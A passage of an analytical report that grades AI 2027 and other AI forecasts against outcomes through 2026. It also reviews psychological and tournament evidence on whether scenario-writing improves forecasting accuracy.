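| The leading company withholds its best model | Yes | 2 | 3 |

The nine graded claims score 13 of 18 points (72%). Kokotajlo's 2021 claims about 2025 and 2026 score lower, at 59%, but he made them four or five years ahead, compared with at most 21 months for these nine.

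A member of the group replied to Second Thoughts that the AI companies' revenue had overtaken the story's path since the February grading. Anthropic's growth also makes the $55 billion target plausible. Fivefold annual growth from almost $20 billion in spring would reach it by about November. The valuation forecast is less certain. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a fifth of the forecast for the end of 2026.

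Whether time horizons are on track depends on the kind of task. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours at a 50% success rate. Kokotajlo estimated in April that horizons were doubling every four months, which would give about 40 hours by the end of the year. That is one working week instead of the forecast three, at a lower success rate. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that by March, public models could already complete half of the software tasks that have easily checked results and would take a person between a month and several years. The horizon for 90% success on these tasks is much shorter.

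In February, a reader thought the public was getting the best coding models only about a month after AI companies' own staff. But in November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain calls its new model too dangerous to release, but mainly wants to use it for research.

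The story's predictions about government have been partly accurate. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, more than a year earlier than in the story. The story has officials drawing steadily closer to the one leading company, but the government has fallen out with Anthropic, one of two leaders. The Pentagon has since labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government's dealings with the industry as a whole remain mostly voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

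The clearest miss was the claim that China's Communist Party would merge the country's AI projects. The AI Futures Project gave the story's chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", a very good grade, but called the next one, "China Wakes Up", "more of a miss". It says it would probably have heard if the merger had happened.

### How the authors' dates moved

The authors' expected dates moved later through 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes part of the reversal to coding agents improving faster than expected. The table shows the median dates for an Automated Coder, a milestone the group considers slightly easier than the story's superhuman coder.

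| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November the group switched to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The whole group now expects it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

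These dates are close to those in the original story, in which AI overtakes human researchers by September 2027. But Kokotajlo's median moved about two years earlier in eight months, so it will probably move again. Even in the group's most aggressive August forecast, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had a probability below 4%. METR's estimate suggests that this happened, so either the group's model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high. The group thinks its model was wrong, but its explanations for the error are still preliminary.

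Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also thinks the change is real. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met this threshold. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

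### Forecasters who told no story

In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people predicted a set of numbers for the end of 2025. They answered separate questions rather than writing a scenario, but many shared the outlook of *AI 2027*, and half expected AI to beat human workers at every task by 2030. The results below are from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

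| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
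| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents also forecast too high a score on SWE-bench, though they missed by less than the story did. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the miss. Epoch AI doubted in its analysis that faulty problems explained the shortfall, since estimates put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But in February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's later page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The scores of 74.5% and 80.9% are therefore a poor guide to how good the models were, and the forecasts of 85% and 88% were predictions about a flawed measure.

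The respondents also underestimated revenue by almost a factor of two. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. But many also assumed revenue would double or triple each year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even with the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. The story's forecast for OpenAI was within about 10%, but it was written a few months later with fresher figures.

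Both groups expected the public to worry about AI more than it did. The respondents overestimated public concern by about a factor of three. The story's writers call their forecast of public attention their biggest error, though they suspect the poll missed a real change.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. With only three questions, the score mostly reflects the low estimate for weapons. The respondents were best at extending benchmark trends and worst at predicting consequences.

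### The four tests

Most of the technologies that each forecast predicted by now have arrived. Companies sell agents that do valuable programming, and models beat graduates on many tests of office work. The automated researcher that both forecasts depend on has not arrived, but neither forecast requires it before 2027.

In 2025, AI progress ran at about 65% of the speed that *AI 2027* forecast. By August 2026 the figure was 70% to 90%, close to the 70% implied by Kokotajlo's own median forecast. The research speed-up that *AI 2027* forecast is now ahead of schedule. Aschenbrenner was roughly right about the trend in effective compute, but his investment forecast was too low and his revenue forecast was too early.

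Five of the events in *AI 2027* have dates clear enough to put in order: the $500 billion valuation, OpenAI's revenue for 2025, the automation of coding, the Pentagon contract and the 1.7-fold speed-up. The forecast put the contract after the first three, but it came before them, so 7 of the 10 pairs of events (70%) are in the forecast order. A random ordering would do at least that well about 24% of the time. The most important sequence, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher to superintelligence, is still in the future, as is almost all of Aschenbrenner's.

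Both forecasts correctly predicted that AI would attract extraordinary amounts of money, but so far they have been wrong about governments. China has not merged its projects, and the United States has not started a national one. Both forecasts also gave secrecy too much weight, since Chinese companies stayed within months of the leaders while working openly. In *AI 2027*, characters seriously debate slowing down only in late 2027, after a leak. But OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits they would not cross until they understood their models better, and Kaplan answered for Anthropic within two weeks.

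## Whether telling a story improves a forecast

Grading a story shows how many of its claims came true, but not whether writing it as a story helped. Kokotajlo might have done just as well in 2021 with a list of dates and probabilities. Psychologists have tested parts of this question and found that stories tend to raise the probability people give to the events in them. That hurts forecasters who already expect too much change and helps those who expect too little.

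### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman describe a test they ran at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would both happen that year. Both groups answered on a nine-step scale from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more".

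A break in relations combined with another event can't be more probable than the break alone, but the forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely. Two similar tests gave smaller effects. The comparison uses geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by large factors.

| Who answered | Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
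| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union break off relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |

Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the oil effect was smaller because a big fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. The invasion was probably less obvious, so mentioning it made more difference.

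Much of the error seems to come from the causal link. In another test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers gave the age to a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman think people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher figure then influences their estimate of both happening.

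Each group in Istanbul saw only one statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* argues that this rules out one objection to the result, that readers took "a break in relations" to mean "a break without an invasion".

A better objection is that mentioning Poland may have reminded analysts of a real danger they had overlooked, so the higher estimate may have been more accurate. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. The break didn't happen in 1983, but that is little evidence of whether its probability had been 0.14% or 0.47%.

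Psychologists have also argued about how general the error is. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that it disappears when questions ask about frequencies, such as how many men out of 100, instead of probabilities. Collins sympathizes with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with the attempt to overturn the original findings. Asking about frequencies helps little with a single historical event, such as a breakdown in relations in 1983, because there are no repeated cases to count.

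Tversky and Kahneman describe a second bias, unrelated to added detail. People who forecast by telling stories favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and neglect equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A story in which AI improves step by step is easy to write. A delay is harder to write convincingly, because it could come from a chip shortage, a new law, a failed training run or many other causes, each of which seems unlikely on its own.

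### Tetlock's scenario exercises

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock writes that scenario consultants encourage businesspeople "to imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would" (quoted on the economics website Econlib, 2006). The consultants claim that this reduces overconfidence. Tetlock tested scenarios on experts by asking them for the probabilities of several possible futures of Canada and Japan, and having them work through detailed stories of how these might come about. The experts then gave the imagined futures higher probabilities, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

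The best forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's book, the self-critical experts he calls foxes, were the most vulnerable to being confused by stories because they took each new one seriously. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, calls this the danger of open-mindedness in its review of the book. Experts who explained everything with one big theory could more easily dismiss a story that didn't fit it.

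Reading stories about a change can make it seem more likely, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an expert gives a 70% chance that a country's situation will stay the same and a 30% chance that it will change. The expert then reads three different stories of change and judges each 20% likely. The probabilities now add up to 130%, and scaling them back to 100% lowers the chance of no change from 70% to 70/130, or 54%.

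If nothing changes, the expert's Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.21. If there is a change, it improves from 0.49 to 0.29.

The exercise therefore harms forecasts on questions where the status quo usually continues, as it does in most of politics, but it could help on subjects where experts underestimate change.

### Scenario training against probability training

The closest thing to a direct test comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that in the first year, 2011–12, the team randomly assigned its forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took an hour or less.

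The probability course taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. The scenario course taught them to question assumptions, identify causes, and imagine a best and a worst case. It also taught them to keep their probabilities consistent, which should prevent the error Tetlock's experts made.

| Training | Forecasters | Average Brier score | Improvement |
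|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 0.42 | – |
| Probability | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Scenario | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |

These scores use an older scale from 0 to 2. Halving them for yes-or-no questions makes them comparable to the other Brier scores in this report. Both courses helped by about the same amount.

The team nevertheless stopped teaching scenarios as a separate course. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, write that probability training was the most effective after one year. This doesn't match the table, most likely because the table covers only people who forecast alone, while the tournament also included teams and people who could see the crowd's forecasts. Chang and colleagues add that the next year's course combined scenario and probability training.

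In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which of ten principles they used for each forecast. Only one principle, looking at similar past events, was associated with significantly better scores. Thinking about "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", the principle closest to writing a scenario, was not significantly associated with scores. These are only correlations, because forecasters chose which principles to apply to each question.

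These forecasters answered questions such as whether a president would still be in office on a given date, and none of them wrote a connected story. The questions stayed open for an average of 109 days. The experiment shows that imagining alternatives need not make people less accurate if they also check that their probabilities add up, but it didn't test the effect of writing a five-year history.

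### Kokotajlo's case for writing stories

Kokotajlo defended storytelling in the interview with Collier. He encourages everyone to make ordinary probability forecasts and considers stories a complement to them. He accepts that each layer of speculation makes a story less probable, but thinks writing one has three benefits.

Telling a story about a possible future tests whether it makes sense. A writer may find that a future they expected has plot holes they can't fix, or that a future they had dismissed follows from steps that each seem reasonable. The first discovery is more reliable. If a knowledgeable writer can't find any route to an outcome, that is some evidence against it. But a story in which every step seems reasonable is the kind that Tversky and Kahneman found misleading.

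Writing a story doesn't reveal every gap in a forecast. Kokotajlo's story did not show how much it would cost for AI assistants to play video games with their users.

Writing a story can also raise questions the forecaster had not thought to ask. Kokotajlo's example is his passage on "chatbot class consciousness", about how chatbots would come to describe themselves and what they want. He says he thought of the question only when his story reached the point where millions of people were talking to chatbots. He predicted that bored customers would push companies away from having chatbots flatly deny that they have feelings. He now thinks this was partly right but that he relied too much on market forces.

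This is his best argument, because a forecaster can't give a probability for something nobody has thought of. Some outside evidence also supports it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used his 2021 story as an early guide to which factors its own AI scenarios should track, such as the supply of computing power. But experts might have identified the same factors by brainstorming, and nobody seems to have compared the two methods.

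The last benefit he gives is that exchanging concrete stories would reveal when people arguing about a "fast" or "slow" takeoff mean different things by the words. The reception of *AI 2027* partly supports him. Because the story gave monthly figures, critics could dispute particular numbers. But many readers also thought its authors expected superhuman AI in 2027, when most of its authors expected it later. A table of probabilities would have avoided that misunderstanding. Collier mentions another problem, that many readers asked why they should trust science fiction at all.

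Collier also asked how much the success of the 2021 story should increase trust in *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," Kokotajlo said. The later story looks fewer years ahead but includes more technological changes, such as entirely new AI designs, which he thinks may make it harder to get right.

### Five futures of cybersecurity

Planners write several stories to reduce the risk of believing one. In 2016 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published five scenarios for 2020 in *Cybersecurity Futures 2020*. The centre described such stories as "hypotheses, not predictions". It drew on more than 100 contributors and thought it not particularly useful to debate which scenario was more likely. Each story includes invented events as warning signs. If similar events start to happen, the world may be moving towards that scenario.

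The table gives this reference's own judgement of whether the signs had appeared by the end of 2020, based on general knowledge.

| Scenario | Main signs | The world in 2020 | Did the signs appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New Normal | People expect hackers to steal their data and defend themselves | Data theft was routine, but most people still banked and shopped online | Mostly |
| Omega | Software accurately predicts and manipulates individuals | Advertisers targeted people, but predictions about individuals were poor | No |
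| Bubble 2.0 | Internet companies that live on advertising collapse | Google and Facebook had record revenue | No |
| Intentional Internet of Things | Networked sensors help to solve problems in health, education and the environment | Connected devices were common and often hacked, with few public benefits | Partly |
| Sensorium | Wearable devices track emotions, and criminals exploit the data | A few early products | Barely |

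Some of the invented events in "The New Normal" closely resembled real ones that followed. In the scenario, hackers expose the data of 50 million Google Drive users in 2018. In September 2018, Facebook announced that attackers had gained access to almost 50 million accounts, a figure it later cut to about 30 million. The scenario also has teenagers in Iowa shutting down their school's virtual classroom in early 2020. In September 2020, police in Miami arrested a 16-year-old for attacks on the school district's online lessons.

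The scenario was wrong about the response, though. Its refrain is that after each attack "nothing changed", but the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, and California passed a privacy law a month later.

"The New Normal" was also the easiest of the five stories to foresee. The center admits that it may look like "more of the same" at first glance. And a set of five different stories has a good chance of including one that fits. As a forecast, the set deserves about as much credit as a correct prediction that an existing trend would continue.

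The center would reply that accuracy is the wrong test, and that good scenarios give people insight into possible futures. That is a reasonable aim, but it is hard to imagine a result that would show the scenarios had failed. A stricter test would be whether organisations that used them were better prepared than others. In October 2016, months after the center published the scenarios, attackers used hijacked cameras and other connected devices to knock major websites offline. Taking the scenario about connected devices seriously could have helped, but this report has no record of anyone doing so.

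Some theorists think planners are right to avoid probabilities. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* bases the practice on the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be if something happened. Several conflicting futures can all be unsurprising, so the answers don't have to add up to a fixed total, as probabilities do. On this view, a planner can reasonably find five incompatible futures plausible, and Tetlock's experts erred only in expressing that feeling as probabilities. But an organisation that has to divide a budget among five dangers needs to know which is likelier, and Shackle's measure gives only a rough answer.

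### Five futures of AI

The Centre for Future Generations built its AI scenarios more systematically. Its researchers listed 25 factors, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest and consulted 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. They considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. *The future of AI* presents the resulting five scenarios, each with two endings, and has a content cutoff of April 2025.

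The ten endings are a poor guide to what is likely because of how the researchers chose them. The researchers left out any future with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. A reader who assumed that the endings covered the likely futures would conclude that powerful open models lead to disaster.

In the "Plateau" scenario, AI runs into technical limits and becomes a useful but narrow tool. The scenario gives dates for events, so its early part can be graded. The grades below are this report's own, on Arb's scale for correctness, and the last column lists signs that would distinguish a plateau from faster progress.

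| Sign | Forecast for | By December 2026 | Correct | Specific to a plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agents catch on before general ones | Late 2025 | Yes, above all in coding | 2 | No |
| A European company almost matches the leaders | Late 2025 | No | 0 | Partly |
| Data centres struggle to find funding | Early 2026 | Investment grew very fast | 0 | Yes |
| Coding agents are routine in software teams | Mid-2026 | Yes | 2 | No |
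| Progress levels off | Late 2026 | It sped up | 0 | Yes |
| Capable models run on phones and laptops | Late 2026 | Yes, but well behind the best | 1 | No |

The "Plateau" scenario scores 5 of 12 points (42%), about the same as the science-fiction writers Arb graded. But all five points come from signs that would also fit rapid progress, and the signs specific to a plateau score zero. The hit rate alone therefore makes the scenario look like a fair forecast, although its central claim was wrong. The Berkeley center similarly says that in its own scenarios, the differences between the indicators matter more than the particular examples.

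The Centre for Future Generations also forecast scores on RE-Bench, the machine-learning test from the 2025 survey of AI forecasters. For 2025 it expected a score of about 0.5 to 1 in its "Plateau" scenario and 1.21 in "Take-off", its fastest scenario. The actual score was 1.13, above the whole "Plateau" range. By the end of 2025, a planner watching only this measure would have had good reason to doubt the "Plateau" scenario.

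But the evidence doesn't yet confirm "Take-off" either. The centre counts AI research as automated when AI can make the whole process at least three times as fast, and the AI Futures Project's estimate for late 2026 was about 1.7 times as fast.

### Forecasters who gave probabilities

Probability forecasts of AI have a mixed record too. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions with known answers so far. Both groups' AI forecasts were far too cautious. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened.

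| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both much worse than always saying 50%. This comparison is crude because the participants were forecasting scores and dates. The four errors are also closely related, since they mostly come from underestimating language models.

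The forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

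The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, though no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Being able to combine forecasts this way is an advantage of probabilities over stories, which a group can't average.

### Comparing two imperfect methods

A year before the tournament, Kokotajlo described the rise of chatbots and agents. His story had AI advancing too slowly more often than too quickly, but it was much closer to what happened than the superforecasters seem to have been, judging by their 9.7% average. Comparing the two is unfair, though, because the selection effect favours his story, while the institute published the results of everyone who took part. He also answered different questions and knew the field well.

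Knowledge probably mattered more than the form of the forecast. On the AI questions, the subject experts and the superforecasters used the same method, but the experts gave the real outcomes two and a half times as much probability. The respondents to the 2025 survey of AI forecasters also told no story, and they came close on several benchmarks. They were looking only one year ahead, and many followed AI closely.

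Stories might have made the tournament's forecasters less cautious about AI, since scenarios raise people's estimates of dramatic events, but the effect would probably have been too small to correct their forecasts. If a story had multiplied the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold medal by 3.4, as adding the invasion of Poland did for the break in relations, their estimate would still have been only about 8%. The same increase would have made their forecasts of carbon removal even less accurate.

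The track records of probability forecasters can also depend on a few events. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* how experts' advantage would have changed if history had gone differently. The advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

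Nobody seems to have run a fair test of whether telling a story improves a forecast. Such a test would randomly assign people with similar knowledge either to write a story before giving probabilities or to give probabilities alone. Both groups would answer the same questions, including some about which of two events would come first, where a story ought to help most. The researchers would then have to wait several years to learn the outcomes.
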